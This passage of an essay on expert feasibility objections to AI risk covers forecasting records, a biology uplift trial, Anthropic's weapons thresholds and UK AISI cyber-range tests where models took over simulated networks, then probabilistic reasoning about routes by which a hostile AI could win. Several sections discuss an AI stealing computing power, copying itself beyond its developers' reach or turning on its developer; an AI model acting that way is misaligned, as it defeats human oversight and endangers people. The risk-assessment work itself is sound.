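Much of this gap may come from how the researchers defined success. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, the source of the 14 percent figure, Fye et al. (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date. Kott and Perconti only required the technology to exist by 2020, and they gave partial credit. Fye et al. also found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when, which fits the history of fusion. But forecasters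 in their study overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it, so fusion's long delays aren't typical of all technologies. Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* was that futurists are often too optimistic about dates, but he hadn't done a systematic survey.

Forecast accuracy also varies with the type of technology. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87 percent for technologies that gather or process information, and 65 percent for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. Albright's panel found about 80 percent for computers and communications, and less than 50 percent for the other fields. Albright suggests that computing did better because it already had steady trends to extrapolate in 1967. If the pattern still holds, people should trust long-range forecasts about new physical machines less than forecasts about software.

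Assessments of futurists have used different samples. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky reports on predictions by three science fiction writers, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Isaac Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent. Luu examined a list of well-known futurists and found that all had poor records. People with deep knowledge of one field did better, but that comparison is less reliable because Luu picked them from memory.

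None of these reviews measures how often experts are right when they say something can't be done. Nearly all the forecasts are claims that a technology will exist, and Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had predicted. Kahn and Wiener also listed ten "radical possibilities" that they didn't expect by 2000, or perhaps ever. Scoring many such lists would test expert dismissals much better than retelling the story of Newcomb.

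### How much a verdict covers

When the Paris academicians stopped examining perpetual-motion machines, they also stopped accepting solutions to three ancient problems in geometry. One was to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Mathematicians proved in the 19th century that no construction within these rules can do this, but the proof doesn't cover constructions that break them. Anyone who makes two marks on the ruler can divide any angle into three equal parts by a method known since Archimedes.

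An expert's argument that an AI could not do something can have the same kind of gap. It is most reliable when it rests on a calculation that leaves a wide margin for error and covers every method, not just the one proposed.

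## Biological weapons and hacking, where feasibility is being measured

Researchers can test whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work and whether it can break into a simulated company network, but they can't test what a superintelligence could build. For both biological weapons and hacking, experts have objected that AI lacks an ability it would need to cause serious harm. These objections are about current AI systems, unlike Smalley's claim about tiny robots, which was about what anyone could ever build. Experiments can therefore test the objections, though a new model can make the results out of date within months.

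### Skill that people can't learn from text

Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't learn from text, such as a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in touch with people who had already built one.

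A common objection about biological weapons relies on the same idea. A beginner might get excellent instructions from a chatbot and still fail in the laboratory. If so, a model's high scores on written biology tests are little evidence that it makes an attack more likely.

The objection is much weaker for people who already have laboratory skills. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). "Could support" doesn't mean any of them wanted a weapon, but a lack of practical skill wouldn't have stopped them.

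### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the objection directly. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that involve skills with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

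On the study's main measure, completing a core set of three tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

It would be easy to conclude that AI made no difference, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Suppose AI had really doubled the odds of success. Five people succeeded without AI and 71 failed, so doubling those odds gives a completion rate of

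$$\frac{2 \times 5}{2 \times 5 + 71} = \frac{10}{81} \approx 0.12,$$

or 12 percent instead of 6.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Their other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. From the combined results of all five tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. So the trial is reasonable evidence against a tenfold boost from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether they gave a modest boost or none.

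The results also complicate the objection from tacit knowledge. Experts had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the people without AI managed it. Other tasks turned out much harder than expected. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people can learn some things by watching that they can't learn by reading. People who had AI came to think it was less helpful than they first thought, while people who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

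The trial is a poor guide to the worst case because the models are now more than a year old and the participants were beginners with only four hours of training in how to use AI. But the trial was also easier than making a weapon, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Even the nine who finished the core tasks were therefore far from showing that they could make a weapon.

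### The case against relying on tacit knowledge

RAND published a paper disputing the weight given to tacit knowledge two months before the trial's results came out. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive, along with past efforts to write down how biologists do difficult work. They use these to list what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can describe those things in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 and report that the models gave accurate guidance on a test case. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

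The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined individual can do more than experts might expect. But it is one success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. Chemistry and biology may also require different skills. The conversations with the three models are evidence of what AI can write, not of what a reader can do with it. Hong and colleagues gave people newer models, and 73 out of 77 still didn't complete the core tasks.

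That doesn't refute Brent and McKelvey, because they are writing about motivated people and the trial measured a group of paid volunteers. A barrier that stops 95 people out of 100 still lets five through. Where one success could be a disaster, the average matters less than how well the most capable and persistent people do, and we can learn very little about them from a trial of 153 beginners.

RAND ran ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and subject experts responded to a fictional pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' policy recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Better evidence about what AI adds to people's abilities could therefore change what governments do.

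### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies assess whether their own models could help people make biological weapons, and Anthropic's assessments are unusually explicit. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

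In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

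Anthropic's verdict on the lower threshold is compatible with the trial, which found no significant benefit for beginners, if models improved between 2025 and 2026 or if the trial was too small to detect the help people were already getting. Anthropic was judging models about a year newer than those in the trial. "Meaningfully help" also doesn't have to mean that most people would succeed, and a boost of 1.4 times might be enough to count.

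In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the test results. Experts who graded one exercise estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Across two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants thought they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model's help. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

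Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but isn't convinced that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in advance. He also wants to know what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Unless Anthropic decides that beforehand, each new model can score a little higher than the last and still seem to fall short.

The objection that AI can't replace a rare expert has therefore held up so far, but the company making the judgement has become less sure of it. The objection is also slow to test. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks for their laboratory work with beginners and another six months to publish, and by then companies had released better models than the ones tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* advises policymakers to ask whether evidence is likely to arrive in time for them to change course.

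### From a weak network to a hardened one

Hacking tests are much faster because everything happens on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets AI models attack them.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

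A sceptic could still reasonably object that the simulated network had no security staff and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI wrote that it couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial site.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones. AISI thought models were increasingly gaining hacking ability from general progress in programming and working independently, rather than from training aimed at hacking. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview doubled the first version's success rate and completed Cooling Tower.

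Meanwhile AISI was building harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a larger organisation with stronger security. Its designers reviewed it for weaknesses and didn't deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find one that they hadn't noticed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed.

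| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

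GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Less than eight months earlier, AISI had said it couldn't tell whether AI could attack well-defended systems. That doubt fit the evidence available in April, but someone who relied on it then would have badly overestimated how long it would last.

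### Why the change was so sudden

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra always did in the runs it completed. A long task can turn a fairly small improvement into a jump like this. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the attacker fails completely if any one goes wrong. With a 90 percent chance of getting each step right, it succeeds with probability

$$0.9^{32} \approx 0.03.$$

With a 99 percent chance at each step, the result is

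$$0.99^{32} \approx 0.72.$$

The percentages are invented, and real models can often retry a failed step, but the example shows why a model that nearly always fails at a long task may not be far from usually succeeding. Partial progress gives an earlier warning than completed attacks do. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but it got through an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

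Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' trial, the people with AI got further through the steps but didn't finish more often. The low completion rate is therefore weaker reassurance than it looks. This doesn't mean a jump is coming in biology, because software can repeat a step thousands of times in an afternoon, while a beginner who spoils a laboratory sample may lose days.

### What the December test left out

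*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests that AISI ran with the models' cyber safeguards turned off, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. A setup mistake also gave GPT-6.2 Astra more initial access than AISI intended.

How much these caveats matter depends on the threat model. Safeguards are very important against a criminal with an ordinary subscription. They are less relevant to an AI that turns against its own developer, since they are mainly meant to refuse dangerous requests from users. The absence of defenders matters in both cases, because a security team that noticed an intruder could disconnect machines, and a model that has never had to avoid detection may be bad at it.

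Twelve successes out of twelve also leave some doubt about the model's true success rate, because a model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of twelve in a row. The bigger uncertainty is that all twelve runs attacked the same range, and a different network might be harder.

The same generation of models still fails other tests. The security company Irregular sets challenges that involve real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Before Astra's release, OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only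 a broad goal.

This leaves sceptics with a narrower objection, that no AI has yet shown it can beat a hardened network while skilled people defend it. That may remain true for a long time or for only a few months. AISI said in April that it planned to build test ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, so anyone who relies on this objection should at least say what test would change their mind.

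### Attacks on real organisations

Simulations can't show how often people use an ability or how much damage they do with it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. There were some worrying accidents over the summer, though, when models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means.

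On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen a rise in attacks to match the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and said the rise had begun in September.

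These statements don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that attacks were already increasing when officials accurately said they hadn't yet seen much of an increase. Organisations take time to notice an attack, work out whether AI was involved and report it, so officials who say they haven't seen it happen are describing the situation some weeks or months earlier.

The November attacks also support part of the sceptics' case. The NCSC found that attackers were using no new weaknesses and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Zero Energy went well beyond this, since the models in AISI's test found a way into a network whose designers had tried to leave none. After the test, the NCSC told organisations to reassess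 their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The agency's Peter Haigh called the result part of "a major step change" in the title of the NCSC's response (2026).

### A danger that experts named late

Researchers can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned about mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some of the scientists had been working towards creating it. Other researchers have since debated the warning.

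Whether or not the warning is right, a careful public list of biological dangers written in 2023 would probably have left out mirror life. This is another reason to doubt Nintil's hope for a fairly complete list. It also means that if a model does badly on every test in a biology evaluation, the results are evidence only about the dangers the test designers had in mind.

But the case doesn't show that many catastrophic dangers remain undiscovered, because we can't infer from one late addition to a list how many items are still missing. Human scientists who knew the field also raised the alarm before anyone had made such an organism, which is some evidence that experts can spot a danger early enough to discuss it.

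### Severe harm and extinction

If no caveats remained, and AI could break into defended networks and help beginners make known weapons, the results could be terrible. But those capabilities still wouldn't establish that AI could cause extinction.

Breaking into a network doesn't kill anyone by itself. An attack that cut off a country's electricity could kill many people, especially in hospitals, but people lived without electricity for nearly all of history, and some still do. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic left hacking out of the main threat models in its August 2026 risk report because it didn't consider hacking catastrophic enough on its own. Mowshowitz understands the argument but thinks the company needs to deal with hacking anyway.

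Biology comes closer, since RAND's extinction study couldn't rule out extinction by a pathogen. But the tests described here measure much less than the ability to cause extinction. The trial measured whether beginners could complete laboratory tasks, and Anthropic's lower threshold is about weapons that already exist. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population in a few years, and the survivors' descendants rebuilt. A disaster on that scale would justify enormous efforts to prevent it, even if it had no chance of killing everyone.

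Evidence that AI can do these things should therefore raise estimates of severe harm more than estimates of extinction. It may matter more for loss of control, because an AI that could break into networks might steal money or computing power, or copy itself to machines its developers can't reach. Whether it could keep what it had taken would depend on how quickly people noticed and cut it off. In AISI's simulation, nobody was trying to detect the AI or cut it off.

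## How a feasibility objection should change an overall risk estimate

When an expert refutes a mechanism of harm, people who took it seriously should lower their estimate of the overall risk. How far they should lower it depends on how likely the AI is to succeed in causing harm by other routes, and on whether those routes could fail for the same reason.

### Independent routes

Suppose a hostile AI far more capable than humans has three named routes to victory. Nanotechnology has a 30 percent chance of working, a pathogen 30 percent, and robot weapons 20 percent. Unnamed routes, which are all those nobody has listed, have a combined 10 percent chance. The figures in this example and its variations are invented.

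If the routes are independent, the AI loses only if all of them fail. Let $p_i$ be the chance that route $i$ works. The chance that at least one route works is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i),$$

where $\prod$ means multiplying the terms together. With these figures it comes to

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.65.$$

Now a chemist shows that nanotechnology won't work. Removing it leaves

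$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50.$$

Nanotechnology had a 30 percent chance of working, but ruling it out lowers the risk estimate by only 15 points, which is the chance that nanotechnology would have worked and every other method would have failed. In all other cases, the AI would have succeeded by another method or failed anyway.

These estimates all apply only if the AI exists and is hostile. If there is an 80 percent chance that developers build the AI, and a 50 percent chance that it is then hostile, the chemist's result lowers the overall risk from about 26 percent to 20 percent.

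Someone else might accept the same three figures but give the unnamed routes a 50 percent chance. Her estimate starts at

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.80$$

and falls to

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.72.$$

She accepts everything the chemist says, but her estimate falls by only about half as much, because she is more worried about routes the chemist hasn't examined.

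### When the routes share an obstacle

Laboratory work might be so slow that it blocks every route. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of this. If it doesn't happen, nanotechnology and the pathogen each have a 60 percent chance of working, robot weapons have 40 percent, and the unnamed routes have 20 percent. Each route on its own is exactly as likely to work as in the first example, since half of 60 percent is 30 percent. But the chance that at least one works is now

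$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.8) \approx 0.46.$$

This is lower than 65 percent because the routes now tend to fail together.

Suppose people learn that nanotechnology fails, but not why. It was certain to fail if the obstacle exists, and had a 40 percent chance of failing otherwise. The probability that the obstacle exists therefore rises to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.71.$$

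That leaves a 29 percent chance that there is no obstacle. In that case, at least one of the remaining routes works with probability $1 - 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.81$. The new total is

$$0.29 \times 0.81 \approx 0.23.$$

The estimate has halved. The pathogen's chance of working has also dropped, from 30 to 17 percent, although nobody has studied it any further.

How far the total falls depends on why nanotechnology fails. If the chemist finds that the machines' tools would stick together, the problem affects only nanotechnology, so the chance of the shared obstacle stays at 50 percent and the total falls only to $0.5 \times 0.81 \approx 0.40$. If the chemist instead proves that slow experiments would block every route, the total falls to zero.

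| What people learn | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology fails; routes independent, unnamed routes at 10% | 65% | 50% |
| Nanotechnology fails; routes independent, unnamed routes at 50% | 80% | 72% |
| Nanotechnology has a flaw of its own; shared obstacle possible | 46% | 40% |
| Nanotechnology fails for an unknown reason; shared obstacle possible | 46% | 23% |
| The shared obstacle exists | 46% | 0% |

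The possibility of a shared obstacle also makes repeated failures much more informative. If the three named routes are independent and all fail, the unnamed routes still have their 10 percent chance of working. But if a shared obstacle is possible and the three fail for unknown reasons, the chance that the obstacle exists rises to about 91 percent, and the unnamed routes have less than a 2 percent chance of working. So "it would use something else" is a good reply to one failure, but it gets weaker with each further failure unless the failures clearly have separate causes.

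The estimate can also rise. If someone showed that slow experiments wouldn't block an AI, the total would go from 46 to 92 percent, even though nobody had shown that any particular route works.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes a 17th-century witch hunt, as told by a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women. The accusers took a bad life to show that a woman was guilty, but they took a good life to show the same thing, because witches try to seem virtuous. Yudkowsky objects that if one of these is evidence of guilt, the other must be evidence of innocence.

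The general rule is that a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. For a hypothesis $H$ and possible evidence $E$,

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E),$$

where $\neg E$ means that $E$ doesn't occur. In the example with a shared obstacle, there is a 30 percent chance of learning that nanotechnology works, which would mean the AI can win. There is a 70 percent chance of learning that it fails, which would lower the estimate to 23 percent. The average is

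$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.23 \approx 0.46,$$

which was the estimate at the start.

If proof that nanotechnology works would raise someone's estimate of AI risk, proof that it fails must lower it. Anyone who became more worried in 2026, when researchers placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon, should have been somewhat reassured when Moriarty's team gave up on diamond. Sceptics who cited Moriarty's difficulties should have become a little less confident after the 2026 result.

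The rise and the fall needn't be the same size. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the AI would win. If she thinks nanotechnology has an even chance of working, a refutation should lower her estimate only to 98 percent. If she is 90 percent sure that nanotechnology works, a refutation should lower her estimate to 90 percent. Kokotajlo gave diamondoid machines only about a 5 percent chance, so he can accept that they are impossible without changing his mind about much else.

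### The chance that the expert is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific argument gives the probability of an event only if the argument is sound. Let $X$ be the event and $S$ the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(S)\,P(X \mid S) + P(\neg S)\,P(X \mid \neg S).$$

When Bethe said that an atomic bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere, he was saying that $P(X \mid S)$ is zero, but $P(X)$ can still be above zero because of the second term.

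Doubt about the chemist's argument makes little difference to the total in the nanotechnology example. Suppose the argument has a 90 percent chance of being sound, and nanotechnology keeps its 30 percent chance of working if it isn't. Nanotechnology then has a 3 percent chance instead of zero. If the routes are independent and the unnamed ones stay at 10 percent, the total is 51 percent instead of 50. People who are unsure about the argument can therefore still lower their estimate by almost as much as if they were certain of it.

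The correction matters far more when an argument gives an extremely low probability. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed. They think one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of how often papers are flawed. One study they cite estimates that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

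Extremely high estimates should also be corrected for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Suppose an argument implies that a hostile AI would win with 99.9 percent probability, but the argument has only a 90 percent chance of being sound. If the AI would have an even chance of winning when the argument is unsound, the overall estimate should be about 95 percent. Anyone who doubts the chemist's objection because experts make mistakes should also doubt their own argument that AI would win.

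An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low because the physical theory of his time didn't include heating by radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test used a model that left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

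Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. A safety analysis for a particle collider put the chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating a strange form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake at each step would mean a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. Two researchers noticed a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to analyse the risk if the Earth had been destroyed.

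Adding a second, independent argument can help more than extending the first. A later study of whether another collider could make dangerous black holes gave three arguments that it couldn't. Such black holes should quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. If they did lose it, similar black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the study's conclusion to be wrong. A chemist who wants to rule out nanotechnology could similarly look for a second reason that doesn't depend on the same chemistry.

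### What the example was for

When an expert refutes a mechanism, the person who proposed it may reply that it was only an example. The strength of this reply depends on why she chose that example.

If someone arguing for AI risk offered the infeasible mechanism as her best case, her other routes to harm are presumably weaker, so people should trust those less too. If she offered it as a minimum example of what the AI could do, she has lost that minimum and needs other evidence that the AI would win. If she chose it only to help people imagine the conflict, its failure may change the risk estimate very little.

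A feasibility objection should usually change the overall risk estimate at least a little. The LessWrong post *Updating on bad arguments* explains that hearing a bad argument for a view can be a reason to change one's confidence in it, even though people can give bad arguments for true claims. A listener who thought she might hear a good argument learns something when she hears a bad one.

For example, suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a strong case exists for expecting the AI to win. She asks for the best mechanism anyone has. If there is a strong case, she expects a 20 percent chance of getting a flawed answer, and if there isn't, an 80 percent chance. After hearing a flawed answer, she should lower the probability of a strong case from 50 percent to

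$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

If she instead knows that the speaker chose a vivid example without checking it, she might expect a flaw 50 percent of the time when there is a strong case and 60 percent of the time when there isn't. The same flawed answer then lowers her probability that there is a strong case only to about 45 percent.

Critics can more easily find flaws in a heavily studied mechanism such as nanotechnology, so finding one is less surprising. But less-studied alternatives may have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for.

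### The proponent's judgement

A failed mechanism can also be evidence about the judgment of the person who proposed it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that people should be wary of deferring too much to Yudkowsky about AI risk, citing wrong or overconfident predictions such as his earlier forecast that nanotechnology would soon cause extinction. Garfinkel calls the examples cherry-picked and mostly doesn't discuss whether Yudkowsky's arguments about AI are right.

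How much this should change an estimate depends on how much the estimate relied on Yudkowsky's judgement. Suppose someone's own view is that the AI has a 20 percent chance of winning, but a forecaster she respects says 90 percent. She weights the two views equally and settles on 55 percent. If she then learns that the forecaster has been badly wrong before, she might give that view only a quarter of the weight, which lowers her estimate to about 38 percent. But if she had never relied on the forecaster, learning this would give her no reason to change her estimate.

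Experts who say something is impossible have track records too. After the Wright brothers flew, people had good reason to trust Newcomb less about aircraft, though not about astronomy.

### Whether the objection assumes human researchers

An expert who says a technology is decades away usually means decades of work by people. titotal's guess that nanofactories would take at least 60 years was of this kind. titotal's discussion of how AI might speed up the work covered only the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion. The guess therefore doesn't directly apply to a far more capable AI.

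Some of the reasons behind the feasibility objection might still apply. titotal points out that an AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, whereas good simulations of molecules can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. People also have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment.

The objection that a technology is decades away is much weaker against a far more capable AI if the delay exists because nobody has had the right idea. If slow experiments are the cause, the same obstacle may also apply to other mechanisms of harm. An expert can help by estimating the two kinds of delay separately.

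### A probability for what nobody has listed

The philosopher Abner Shimony included a catch-all hypothesis in his account of scientific reasoning, the hypothesis that every theory proposed so far is false. According to Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Shimony took it seriously because science is difficult and the theory that eventually succeeds is often one that nobody had thought of at the time. Scientists should therefore give fairly low probabilities to existing theories and a fairly high one to the catch-all.

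But Shimony didn't want the catch-all to leave too little probability for other hypotheses. In *Vindication*, he says any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a high enough probability that evidence could eventually lead people to accept it. He also warns that nobody could learn anything if vague suspicions of unspecified errors could undermine every test. Expecting unnamed routes to work is no reason to ignore a chemist's evidence about a named one.

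The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives historical evidence that people overlook possibilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes in *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. When Aristotle's physics was dominant, the available evidence also supported later theories that nobody had yet imagined, and the same was true of Descartes' physics and then Newton's. Stanford concludes that today's best theories probably have equally good rivals that nobody has conceived. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that the record shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that any are likely to exist now.

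If Stanford is right, there is an unconceived rival as plausible as the best known theory, and it must get about as much probability. Scientists then can't be more than about 50 percent confident in the best theory, even after they eliminate every other known one.

This reasoning doesn't fully apply to AI. Light has some nature, so if every known theory of light is false, an unknown one must be true. But an AI may have no way to win, so if every named route fails, the unnamed ones may all fail too. Stanford's history is a reason to expect that people have overlooked some possible routes, but it doesn't show that those routes would work.

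Another way to set the figure for unnamed routes is to estimate how often a capable attacker wins by a method the defenders hadn't listed. This follows Salmon, who treats starting probabilities as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. The designers of AISI's hardest simulated network didn't know of a way in, and two AI models found one in every run they completed. This is a real example, but it involved only software and nobody was defending the network.

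Researchers could also estimate how incomplete a list of dangers is by having two teams write lists separately. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. They mark some fish, release them and see how many turn up in the next catch. If one team lists 12 kinds of danger, the other lists 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is $12 \times 10 / 8 = 15$. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. If only 3 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 and about 21 would be missing. The estimate covers only dangers that people could think of, and two teams with the same training may miss the same ones. It would therefore tend to be too low for the number of routes a much more capable AI could find.

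When someone names a new route, they should usually subtract its probability from the estimate for unnamed routes. The philosopher John Earman calls this "shaving off". Suppose the unnamed routes have a 10 percent chance, and someone identifies one that accounts for 6 points of it. If the routes are independent, the others now have about a 4 percent chance, and the overall estimate stays the same. Adding the new route without lowering the old figure would count it twice. But if the discovery shows that people had searched less thoroughly than they thought, they may also need to raise their estimate for the remaining unnamed routes.

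### The objection that any figure is arbitrary

The statistician Dennis Lindley didn't think unlisted hypotheses were much of a problem. In an exchange with George Barnard, reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), he said people could set aside a small probability, ε, for hypotheses nobody had suggested yet, and bring in a brilliant new one if someone thought of it the next day.

But ε might not be small. In the first example, changing the figure for unnamed routes from 10 to 50 percent raised the total from 65 to 80 percent. Salmon thinks it is hopeless even to say how well the catch-all fits the evidence, because we would have to guess "the future history of science". Sterpetti and Bertolaso (2018) argue in *The Pursuit of Knowledge and the Problem of the Unconceived Alternatives* that these unknown possibilities are one reason people can't assign probabilities objectively when reasoning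 beyond what they know. The philosopher Philip Kitcher would rather keep his confidence in a good theory until there is a specific rival.

Kitcher's policy makes sense for deciding whether to believe a theory, but it is riskier for deciding whether to build a dangerous technology, because it could be too late to prevent harm by the time a critic names the right mechanism.

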